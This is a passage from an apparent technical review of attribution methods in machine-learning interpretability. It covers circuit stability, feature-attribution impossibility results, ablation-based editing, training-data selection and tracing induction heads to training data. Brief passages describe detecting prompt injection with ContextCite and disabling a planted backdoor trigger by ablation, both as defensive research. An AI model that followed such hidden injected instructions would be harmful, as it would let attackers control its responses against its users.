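| Random seed of the certified method | ImageNet classifiers | 0.97 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it scores at least 0.8 under resampling. The certified method reached 0.97, so high stability is possible, but that result comes from image networks, and the method might not do as well on language models.

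Changing the settings of the search had the largest effects. In one task, a language model has to complete a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of the search found 28 connections for this task and another found 10, with only three in common (an overlap of 0.086). Yet the two circuits were about equally faithful, each disagreeing with the full model on roughly 20% of prompts. On the name task, the circuits from two versions shared a single connection, but both disagreed with the model about 69% of the time. That result is weaker evidence about circuits in general, because neither circuit worked well.

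Méloux and colleagues trace some of the instability to variation in the scores. When they measured the exact effect of ablating each connection in GPT-2-small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half of the mean. When they approximated the effect with attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. If the standard deviation is half of the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the standard error to 5% of the mean. The larger difficulty may be the cutoff that decides which connections belong to the circuit. When many connections have similar scores, small errors change which of them are included.

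A better estimator can help with this. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* improves on integrated gradients by weighting each gradient by how far the activation moved at that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, and the output's slope is 1 and then 3. The output rises by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Integrated gradients weights both slopes equally and estimates a rise of 2. The researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task. Across these sets, circuits found with the corrected scores overlapped at least as much as those found with integrated gradients, and often more.

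No estimator can remove variation that comes from the model. The same paper searched GPT-2-small for a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task. The prompts fell into two groups by sentence template, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. The paper concludes that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because the task can be phrased in endless ways. Training models to be sparse did not solve the problem.

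This seems to conflict with the 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, but Méloux and colleagues found one circuit for each whole dataset, which averages over phrasings, and they did not paraphrase the verb task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* also reports less pessimistic results. It tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task works on another, and only seven of 136 pairs of variants failed in both directions.

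Circuits with different connections can also have similar effects. *CircuitSteer* uses each circuit to build vectors that, when added to the model's activations, reduce an unwanted behaviour. Although the sycophancy circuits had an overlap of only 0.58, their vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97 and reduced sycophancy by nearly the same amount. If attribution is treated as prediction, stable effects matter more than identical connections. The overlap figures for language models all come from models with fewer than three billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading systems.

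The evidence for inputs is older. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies from 2018 to 2021 in which small changes to an input, or a different random initialisation, radically changed the explanation. It also notes that people can deliberately change the explanation without changing the prediction. The survey by Zhang and colleagues says that all three kinds of attribution are inconsistent because they all use sampling, random optimisation and settings that the results are sensitive to. The experiments on circuits and training data confirm the inconsistency, but its causes differ more between the kinds of attribution than the survey suggests.

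### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can be no better than guessing when used to predict how a model responds to small changes in an input. Someone refused a loan might want such a prediction to find out whether a slightly higher income would help.

The theorem applies to methods that are both linear and complete, in the sense defined earlier for integrated gradients. For a baseline that covers many cases, completeness means:

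sum of the scores = M(x) − E[M(X)], with X drawn from the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, the method gives each input the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

There are also two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its actual value and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

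The argument has four steps:

1. Fix how the model behaves near x, for instance that its output rises with the input.
2. Adjust the model outside the neighbourhood until its average output over the baseline has any desired value.
3. For a model that depends on one input, completeness makes the score equal M(x) minus that average. The score can therefore be any number, whatever the model does near x.
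4. Build a rising model and a falling model with the same score. Any rule that uses only the score must treat them alike.

Two models that each take a single input, x, illustrate this. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, so it is 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives the input x = 1 a score of 1 in both models. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

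For any rule that tries to tell rising models from falling ones, the chance of being right on the worst-case rising model plus the chance on the worst-case falling model is at most 1, which a coin flip achieves. Because this result covers only the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the methods could tell if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output responded to small changes at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

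The theorem does not formally cover most surrogates fitted to ablations, because least-squares scores need not be complete. For the three duplicates considered earlier, the fitted scores sum to only 1.5, although the output changes by 2. But being outside the theorem's scope does not help with the question about small changes. Models A and B both output 1 when x is kept and 0 when it is replaced by the baseline, so any method that uses only those ablations must give both models the same score.

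For both models, the score of 1 correctly gives the effect of removing x. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how well a surrogate can predict the kind of ablations used to fit it. Such a surrogate can still fail, for example because of interactions, but researchers can measure the failure on new subsets. Using its scores to answer a question about changes that nobody measured is risky.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then querying the model directly. Suppose the output can change by at most L times the change in an input. They show that n random queries within a distance δ detect a response of at least ε with a probability of at least:

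1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, reaching about 20,000 for ten inputs changed together.

The theorem could extend to components if we treat a layer's activations as the inputs to the rest of the network. For training data, an example's weight can vary continuously, but it is unclear whether training could produce every function of the weights that the proof needs. When elements can only be kept or removed, small changes are impossible, but Shapley values still have a similar problem. In the toy case, a and c both have a Shapley value of 1, so the scores don't show that removing a changes nothing while removing c lowers the output by 1. The example applies to any kind of element, but it is a single counterexample, not an extension of the theorem.

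### The choice of output function

Attribution scores also depend on which number researchers choose to explain. In circuit studies, they often choose the difference in logits between the right answer and a particular wrong one, or the difference in probabilities. Méloux and colleagues used the logit difference for the name and verb tasks and the probability difference for the task with years. In data attribution, researchers often choose the loss, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the right token's probability.

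These choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model should continue a sentence with "John", and the only alternatives are "Mary" and "the". Removing element d makes "Mary" more likely, while removing element e makes "the" more likely.

| Elements kept | Logits of John, Mary, the | Logit difference, John − Mary | Probability difference, John − Mary | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
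| All except d | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| All except e | 3, 1, 4 | 2 | 0.22 | 1.35 |

d has an effect of 1 on the logit difference, and e has none. But removing e raises the loss more than six times as much as removing d (1.11 against 0.17). The probability difference also ranks e first, because probabilities must sum to 1 and some of the probability of "John" moves to "the". The correct-class margin, which compares "John" with whichever wrong answer is strongest, ranks e first too.

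Each ranking is right for its own output function. The logit difference helps show how a model chooses between two names, but it can't detect an element that keeps the model from outputting something other than those names. The calculation uses only the outputs, so d and e could be training examples, attention heads or sentences, but it doesn't show how often real rankings disagree. A comparison between kinds of attribution should use the same output function for all of them. Otherwise, differences between output functions may look like differences between data, components and inputs.

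### Evidence and analogy

The table separates failures that researchers have demonstrated for each kind of attribution from those that so far rest on an analogy.

| Failure | Inputs | Components | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores barely depend on the trained weights | Evidence: guided backpropagation fails the original tests, while plain gradients pass | Analogy: methods can find plausible circuits in random networks, but ablation scores do depend on the weights | Partial evidence: untrained models give useful scores, which is a fault only when explaining one particular model |
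| Scores vary with seeds, prompts or settings | Evidence: mostly older studies | Evidence: circuits in small language models vary, though their effects can be more stable | Evidence: scores vary between seeds, and common estimates lose accuracy in some networks |
| Complete and linear scores can't reveal the effect of small changes | Proof, with supporting experiments | Analogy: plausible for activations, but not proved | Analogy: unclear whether the assumptions hold |
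| The ranking depends on the output function | Shown by arithmetic | Shown by arithmetic | Shown by arithmetic |

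## Does predicting an ablation explain the model?

A surrogate could avoid all of these failures and still not show how a model computes its answer. Many people who study components want to know the mechanism, meaning the steps a network carries out and where each one happens. Ablation data include only which elements were present and what the output was, and different mechanisms can produce the same data.

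### Two mechanisms with the same ablation table

In the toy case, a and b add a total of 2 to the output whether one or both are present, and c adds 1. If a, b and c are components, at least two designs would behave this way. In a shared design, a and b each pass on a value of 2, and a later step caps their sum at 2. In a backup design, a passes on 2, and b reads a's value and supplies only what is missing, so b passes on 0 as long as a works.

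If removing a component sets its value to 0, both designs give the same output for all eight subsets. A surrogate fitted to those outputs would therefore be the same for both, even if it included every interaction and made no errors. Other experiments can distinguish the designs.

| Measurement | Shared design | Backup design |
|---|---|---|
| Value of b with nothing removed | 2 | 0 |
| Output with a removed | 3 | 3 |
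| Output with a removed and b held at its usual value | 3 | 1 |
| Output with a's value doubled | 3 | 5 |

The same limit applies to inputs and training data. Two programs that compute the same function have the same ablation table for their inputs, whatever steps they take. Retraining can show that certain images caused a prediction, but not what the network learned from them.

### Can experiments single out one mechanism?

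The objection is strongest if other methods can find the true mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can compute XOR in several ways, including "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x".

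The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed. An interpretation of a circuit assigned each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit allowed 536 interpretations on average.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

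Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

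Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may not have this problem, but say that anyone who expects it to disappear should show why. Their counts also combine two situations. Several circuits can each reproduce the output because the network is redundant, as in the toy case, where keeping either a and c or b and c gives the full output. Those circuits do not give contradictory predictions about ablations. The hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit are a harder problem, because they assign different computations to the same neurons.

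Mechanistic explanations also have to pass tests of prediction, and more than one can pass, which weakens the objection to surrogates. The objection still partly holds because researchers can test a mechanism with many kinds of intervention, and each kind may rule out some candidates.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

Philosophers and statisticians distinguish necessary causes from sufficient ones. A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, and sufficient if adding it would have produced the outcome. Removing an element from the full set tests whether it is necessary, and adding it to an empty set tests whether it is sufficient.

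Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, turn these ideas into two probabilities for input features:

sufficiency = P(the outcome occurs, given that the factor is present)

necessity = P(the factor is present, given that the outcome occurs)

In the toy case, let the outcome be the full output of 3, with all eight subsets equally likely. Three subsets give that output, and all of them contain c, so c has a necessity of 1. One of the four subsets containing c gives only 1, so c has a sufficiency of 3/4. The pair a and c always gives 3, so its sufficiency is 1, but its necessity is 2/3 because b can replace a.

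Additive scores don't show this difference, because a and c both score 1. Watson and colleagues prove that a Shapley value is the average increase in sufficiency when a feature joins a set. Their own method instead lists the smallest sufficient sets, which here are {a, c} and {b, c}. These sets show that a and b are interchangeable.

Such a list is more informative than three equal scores, but it still comes from the ablation table. The shared and backup designs have the same necessary and sufficient sets, so we can know that a circuit is both necessary and sufficient without knowing what it computes. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes work by Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero. They found circuits that were necessary, sufficient and small enough to reverse-engineer, but the models lost some capability.

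### Understanding should allow prediction

Shah and colleagues defend component modeling by arguing that if we understand how components shape a prediction, we should be able to estimate how ablating some of them would change it. This makes prediction necessary for understanding but not sufficient, because an explanation that predicts ablations correctly may still miss the mechanism.

Whether an explanation of a model should predict an ablation's effect depends on how the component is removed. Someone could know a network's algorithm and still fail to predict the effect of zeroing a head, because the zeros may disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to the algorithm. Shah and colleagues do not claim to have found mechanisms, and they present their approach as a complement to work that interprets individual components.

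On a pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, an explanation only needs to help people predict or control the model. Their example is a dispute over a method for finding where a network represents a variable. Makelov and colleagues warned that the method's interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the explanations still allowed prediction and control. On this view, we should judge attribution scores by how well they help people predict or control the model.

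### Editing a model by ablation

Shah and colleagues made the edits in the earlier table with a method called COAR-Edit. It ranks components by how differently they score on target and reference examples, using a t-statistic:

t = (mean target score − mean reference score) / √(s_T²/n_T + s_R²/n_R)

Here s² is the variance of the component's scores within a set and n is the number of examples. Suppose a filter's scores average −0.5 on 20 target images and 0.1 on 20 reference images, with a variance of 0.2 in each set. Then t = −0.6/√0.02, or about −4.2. Ablating this filter should raise the target margins by 0.5 on average and lower the reference margins by only 0.1. COAR-Edit ablates the components with the most negative t to improve performance on the targets, or those with the most positive t to worsen it.

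The edits needed few examples and often carried over to new images. Zeroing eight filters made a network forget chain-link fences, and this edit also worked on sketches. The edit for the group of bird photos on which the network did worst used 20 training images from each group, and it improved performance about as much as specialised training methods did. Ten pairs of images, with and without the planted trigger, were enough to disable it. That edit raised the correlation between the network's outputs on such pairs from 0.41 to 0.92.

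Shah and colleagues also edited CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Adding a word such as "taxi" to a photo of a household object can make CLIP misclassify it. Ablating 300 components, chosen using 15 pairs of images with artificially added text, raised accuracy from 51% to 89% on new images of this kind and from 54% to 86% on photos containing real text.

None of these edits required knowing what any component detects. Each edit is an ablation, so predicting the effects of ablations well is enough to choose it. But Shah and colleagues say that ablation is probably not the most effective way to edit a model, and they suggest combining their scores with methods that adjust the weights.

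### Choosing training data by predicted effect

An additive surrogate also makes it simple to select training data, because the k examples that should produce the best model are the k with the most favourable scores.

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) did this in *DSDM* with about 217 million passages from a web crawl. They used TRAK to estimate how each passage would change a language model's loss on a target task, then trained models on the passages predicted to lower that loss most. On four tasks, models with 125 million parameters matched or beat a model trained on random passages with ten times the compute. When they selected data for three tasks together and tested on a wider range of tasks, models trained on random data needed twice the compute to do as well. These models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, which was small for 2024.

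The selected text was often not what a person would choose. For a question-answering task based on Wikipedia passages, it included advice on buying leather sofas. For two other tasks, much of it looked like nonsense. Two standard methods that choose text resembling the target task did not consistently beat random selection. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that their method may have helped partly by excluding misleading examples, but the scores alone don't show why the chosen text works. In a later benchmark, Jiao and colleagues found a much smaller gain from gradient-based selection, and a simple classifier did slightly better. The benefit therefore depends on the method and the tasks.

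In *DataMIL*, Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Testing every candidate dataset on a robot would take too long, so they predicted the loss on a few held-out demonstrations instead. They tested the method on more than 60 simulated and real tasks. In one simulated task, a robot controller trained on the selected tenth of the data succeeded seven times as often as one trained on all of it. The method also found useful demonstrations for a type of robot that did not appear in the data.

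The best and worst demonstrations usually looked alike and often came from the same dataset or type of robot. Dass and colleagues suggest that robots in similar situations may have taken very different actions, some of which would mislead the new robot. They leave the effect of such differences on learning to future work.

*GUILD* uses predicted effects to decide which demonstrations to collect next. A model that processes images and text proposes practice tasks, and people or scripts collect a few demonstrations of each. The method uses metagradients to estimate how much each demonstration helps on the target task, then collects more demonstrations of the practice task with the highest average estimate, and repeats. On real robots, this improved average performance by about 25% over collecting equal numbers of demonstrations for each proposed task. In simulation, it also did better than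 the average of eight roboticists who chose tasks themselves.

GUILD recomputes its scores after every batch because each additional demonstration of the same kind is less useful. Selecting once by additive scores can't account for this, and might choose ten near-duplicates if each scored well. Better selection therefore requires predicting how demonstrations interact, but doesn't require knowing how the trained model works.

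### Finding the sentences behind a response

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested three uses of ContextCite's scores. The first two used questions from two datasets, with 1,000 examples from each.

The ContextCite paper checked an answer by giving the language model only the sentences that had contributed most to it and asking whether the answer followed. The model judged its own answers much more accurately this way than with the whole context. ContextCite selected the sentences, but the model still had to judge whether they supported the answer.

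The researchers also had the model answer again using only the highest-scoring sentences. This improved its answers on both datasets, probably because the original contexts contained a lot of irrelevant text.

The third use was detecting prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a web page or document to control a model's response. When an attack succeeds, the hidden instruction should have a large effect on the response. ContextCite ranked it the most influential source more than 95% of the time, for both handwritten and optimised attacks. A person reviewing the flagged sentence doesn't need to know how the model processed it.

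### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against using attribution to guide editing. The researchers used causal tracing to find which layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, carried 652 facts. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", then restores the normal activations in a few layers and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. The researchers compared the results with the success of ROME, a method that changes the weights of one layer to make the model state a chosen falsehood.

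The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success. Adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where people usually apply ROME to GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But this can't fully explain tracing's weak results, because Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

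Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing depend on different things: tracing measures where information about a fact appears as the model processes a sentence, while editing depends on where a change in the weights can override that information. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that only some happen to do so.

The result on causal tracing and ROME doesn't contradict COAR-Edit, which scores components with the same kind of ablation it uses to edit. Causal tracing restores activations, while ROME changes weights, so accurately predicting the effect of one may not help predict the effect of the other. Matching the two more closely helped only a little. When the edit used the same noisy input as tracing and aimed to recover the right answer, tracing explained an additional 3% or so of the variance, compared with 1.5% in the other experiments.

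In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked the reverse question, whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. Earlier researchers had used simple classifiers to find 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to encode truthfulness. Adding a fixed vector to these heads' outputs made the model more truthful, and worked much better than doing the same to random heads. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the original 16, and nearly as well as editing all the heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone was enough.

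An optimised edit can add new behaviour almost anywhere in a model, so its success is weak evidence about where the original behaviour is located. Zeroing a component is less prone to this problem because there is no replacement value to optimise. Choosing 8 filters out of 22,720 is still a large search, so COAR-Edit's results on new images are better evidence for the method than its results on the images used to choose the filters.

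More recent studies of causal tracing have had mixed results. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the answer to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, and found that tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across the layers of one model but only 0.33 in another. In a model that processes images and text, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that editing layers chosen by tracing worked slightly better on most measures than always editing the last three. Tracing can suggest which layers to try, but it's safer to test the edit at several layers.

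### Which uses need a mechanism?

Many practical uses need only accurate predictions for the change someone plans to make.

| Use | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data | Predictions of how models trained on different selections will perform |
| Disabling a behaviour by ablation | Predictions for that ablation, on both target and other examples |
| Flagging a hidden instruction | A ranking of the sentences by their effect |
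| Editing a fact by changing weights | Tests of the edit at different layers |
| Explaining why a passage or component helps | A mechanism |
| Predicting a kind of intervention nobody has tested | A mechanism, or new experiments |

Knowing the mechanism would also help when there are too many cases to measure. Each COAR score applies to one image, so a new image requires new ablations. If researchers knew what a filter detects and how later layers use its output, they could predict the filter's effect on images they had not tested.

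They would still have to check such predictions, because two explanations can agree on every experiment so far and differ on the next. For example, someone who knew the result of every possible removal in the toy case might still not know whether doubling the value of component a would give an output of 3 or 5.

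## How is training data traced to internal components?

COAR can find the filters behind a network's mistake, but not the training images that made those filters respond as they do. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, criticises most mechanistic interpretability work for neglecting the ultimate cause of the structures it finds. Data attribution can address this if the output function f(S) measures a component of the trained model instead of one of its predictions. The elements are still training examples, and removal still means training without them.

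For example, f(S) could be a head's attention weight on the previous token after training on S. It could also be the result of a second ablation, such as how far the correct token's logit falls when we zero the head in the model trained on S. In either case, a training example with a positive score strengthens the component.

These output functions make sense only if the retrained model has a counterpart to the component. *Position* describes research in which the heads most responsible for distinguishing word senses appeared in different layers depending on the random seed. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by fixing the seed and the data order, as in the single-model setting.

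### Induction heads

Much of this work concerns induction heads. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. For instance, after "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text, it makes "Lovelace" more likely whenever "Ada" reappears.

The induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each token to the one before it. The position of "Lovelace" therefore carries the information that "Ada" came just before. At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to that position and copies "Lovelace". Many researchers think induction heads underlie much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text.

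The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head behaves this way. Researchers repeat a sequence of random tokens and record how much the head attends from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. In the Pythia language models discussed below, an induction head's score starts at about 0.1 and then rises to 0.4 or 0.5 within a short part of training.

### Mechanistic Data Attribution

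Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, trace such heads to individual training sequences. Their method, MDA, has four steps:

1. Choose a component and find the window of training in which it forms.
2. Keep only the parameters that belong to it. An induction head has query and key weights, which determine where it attends, and value and output weights, which determine what it copies.
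3. Define a probe, a differentiable measure of how well the component does its job. For an induction head, the probe is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the token it should copy, on random repeated sequences.
4. Estimate how each training sequence affects the probe.

The last step uses the same influence function as before, with the probe as the output f. Both gradients and the Hessian H cover only the component's parameters, and MDA approximates H with EK-FAC. Suppose the component has one parameter, with a probe gradient of 3, an H of 2 and a loss gradient of −0.2. The score is −3 × ½ × (−0.2) = 0.3. The score is positive because raising the parameter both lowers the sequence's loss and strengthens the head.

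The probe for previous-token heads is the average attention to the preceding token on random text. Only the query and key weights matter, because the probe does not measure what the head copies.

Restricting the calculation to one component saves computation but omits indirect effects. Suppose an induction head's strength is u × v, where u comes from the previous-token head and v from the induction head itself, and both equal 1. A training sequence that raises only u by 0.1 strengthens the behaviour by 0.1, yet MDA would give it a score of 0 for the induction head. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge this gap, but argue that adding up influence along the whole path would make it hard to tell which head a sequence had affected.

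### Timing and outcome

Chen, Luo and Pan tested the scores by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They scored all of the roughly 0.7 to 1.2 million training sequences in each window and usually selected the top 8% to 10%. In one set of runs, they blocked the selected sequences from updating the model, and in another, they inserted extra copies. They followed the random seeds and data order of Pythia's original training.

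Deleting the selected sequences delayed or suppressed both kinds of head, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random sequences had little effect. But the heads eventually reached similar strength in all runs, so the selected data affected when the heads formed more than whether they formed. Because a sequence can have a large effect on a head's strength halfway through the window and almost none on its final strength, the output function has to specify when to measure the head.

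Redundancy in the data probably explains this. When the researchers blocked a random 95% of the sequences in the window, the induction head still grew noticeably. Evidently, many sequences can teach the same pattern, like a and b in the toy case, so others can compensate when a few are removed.

Several checks suggest that MDA identifies more than generally useful text. Chen, Luo and Pan built a control set that matched the selected sequences in repeated token pairs and triples, subject area and entropy (a measure of unpredictability). The selected sequences still sped up the head's formation more than the control set did. For the smallest model, they also zeroed the head at different points in training and measured how much the correct token's logit dropped on a copying task. This drop ranked the retrained models in the same order as the prefix-matching score did.

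A change in one head may still overstate the change in the whole model. In the 160-million-parameter model, the intervention weakened some heads and strengthened others. One head's induction score fell by 0.26 while others seemed to take over its role. This resembles self-repair, in which other heads compensate when one is ablated in a finished model, but here the other heads changed during training.

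### Repetition and in-context learning

The highest-scoring sequences were highly repetitive, including LaTeX, program code, database records and XML files that list colour settings in nearly identical blocks. Some were meaningless, such as "Aczg" repeated many times. Among sequences with positive scores in the smallest model, the top 10% accounted for up to half of the total influence. Sequences that scored highly for one induction head also tended to strengthen the others, which suggests that the model learns the pattern from them, not something specific to one head.

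Chen, Luo and Pan also tested whether induction heads contribute to in-context learning. They measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than over the first 50. Deleting the influential sequences reduced this difference, and duplicating them increased it, matching the changes in the heads.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation across ordinary training runs, but repetitive text might also improve in-context learning through other components. Chen, Luo and Pan accept that hidden confounders are possible. A more direct test would be to ablate the induction heads in each retrained model and check whether the difference in in-context learning disappears.

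The researchers then had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, extract about 900 patterns from the 2,000 highest-scoring sequences for the smallest Pythia model and write programs to produce similar text. They inserted between 10,000 and 100,000 of these synthetic sequences into the training data, depending on the model, and measured the induction heads at the end of the training interval.

| Model | Source of the patterns | Baseline score | Score with synthetic data | Change |
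|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 14M model | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31M | 14M model | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70M | 14M model | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160M | 14M model | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |
| 160M | 160M model | 0.508 | 0.521 | +2.6% |

The patterns from the smallest model worked better on the largest model than the largest model's own patterns did. A description of useful data can thus transfer between models, while a component's score rarely does because its counterpart in another model is hard to identify. In small amounts, generated text was also more effective than real high-scoring sequences, but with 100,000 sequences the real ones did better, probably because they were more varied.

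### Evidence from larger models

Chen, Luo and Pan also ran MDA on OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They did not retrain these models, so the results are only qualitative. The highest-scoring sequences contained more abstract repetition than those for Pythia, such as lists of months with a number after each. Computing the scores took 384 GPU-hours for the larger model, compared with 11.6 for the smallest Pythia model.

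Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a retraining test on a larger model in *What Should Data Teach?*. They used MDA scores to help choose which 1.2 billion tokens to train a 1.485-billion-parameter model on first. The full training set was the same as in an ordinary run. After 82 billion tokens, the model already predicted held-out text better than the ordinary model did after 100 billion, and it continued to predict it better until the end of training.

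An early change in the order of the data can therefore have a lasting benefit, even if it mainly affects how soon a component forms. But the curriculum combined MDA scores with a particular order of skills, so the scores alone may not account for the whole gain. A narrower comparison varied only the stage of training the scores came from. Data chosen with scores from the period when the heads were forming gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 2.6% lower than data chosen with scores from the end of that phase.

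### Susceptibilities

A different approach measures how a component would respond to a small shift in the training data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, make many small random changes to one head's weights, with changes that greatly raise the loss being rare. The head's susceptibility to a token is:

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

Here φ is how much changing the head raises the model's average loss L, and ℓ is the loss on the token in its context. Suppose four changes raise L by 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, and the corresponding values of ℓ − L are 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.4. The covariance between φ and ℓ − L is 0.06 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, so χ = −0.02. A negative χ suggests that the head helps predict this token, because the changes that raise the average loss most are especially harmful to this prediction.

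Baker and colleagues prove that the same quantity is, up to a constant factor, the rate at which the average of φ would change if the training data contained slightly more of that token. Replacing φ with the loss on a test example gives a Bayesian version of the influence function. However, the calculation applies to a theoretical distribution of weights near the trained model, which ordinary training may not follow.

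Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a language model with 3 million parameters, then looked for the main patterns of variation. The second-largest pattern separated the heads in the known induction circuit from the rest in all four training runs, although it accounted for less than 2% of the variance. This agreement with earlier findings is encouraging, but they did not test the scores by retraining on altered data.

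Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did so with the same architecture. They identified the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit and multiplied the loss on those tokens by a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 throughout training, with four models for each weight. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. A weight of 4 made them form sooner and become stronger, and these models often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

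In Wang and Murfet's experiment, changing the data changed the outcome as well as the timing, probably because they suppressed the relevant tokens across the training data, while Chen, Luo and Pan deleted only the top tenth or so of the sequences in one window. If the data were redundant, the remaining sequences could still have produced the same outcome. The models also differed greatly in size, so the two experiments are not a controlled comparison.

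Wang and Murfet also used susceptibilities to influence which algorithm a network learned. The network had to judge whether brackets were correctly nested, but the training data let it succeed by counting them. Adding sequences that were almost nested made all 100 retrained networks count. Adding sequences with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets raised average accuracy on a test of true nesting from 0.31 to 0.50.

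The second result went in the predicted direction, but it did so because the new data made the nested solution simpler. Wang and Murfet had meant the data to make the counting solution more complex, which in theory would make training less likely to find it. They suggest that the linear estimate may have failed because they changed the data too much.

### When an example matters

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that an example's influence can change sign during training. They trained a small network to learn the features of animals and plants. Learning about dogs helped the network with sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, but hurt once it began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog example produced a similar pattern. In a small language model, giving induction patterns more weight sped up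 the formation of the induction circuit more when done just as the circuit began to form than when done earlier.

Lee and colleagues show that the stage at which the model trains on a sequence can matter a lot. This is compatible with MDA's finding that influential sequences are spread evenly through the training data, because the experiments varied different things. Chen, Luo and Pan replaced the influential sequences in one 100-step interval with others from earlier or later in the data, and these worked too, so a sequence's position in the original data mattered little.

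### Influence on internal features

Many behaviours have no known circuit to use as a target. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead measure a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept such as "evil":

f = v · a(x)

Here a(x) is the list of activations at one layer for a prompt x, and v is the direction. The direction can come from a probe (here, a simple classifier) or from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The influence function then uses the gradient of f instead of the gradient of a test example's loss.

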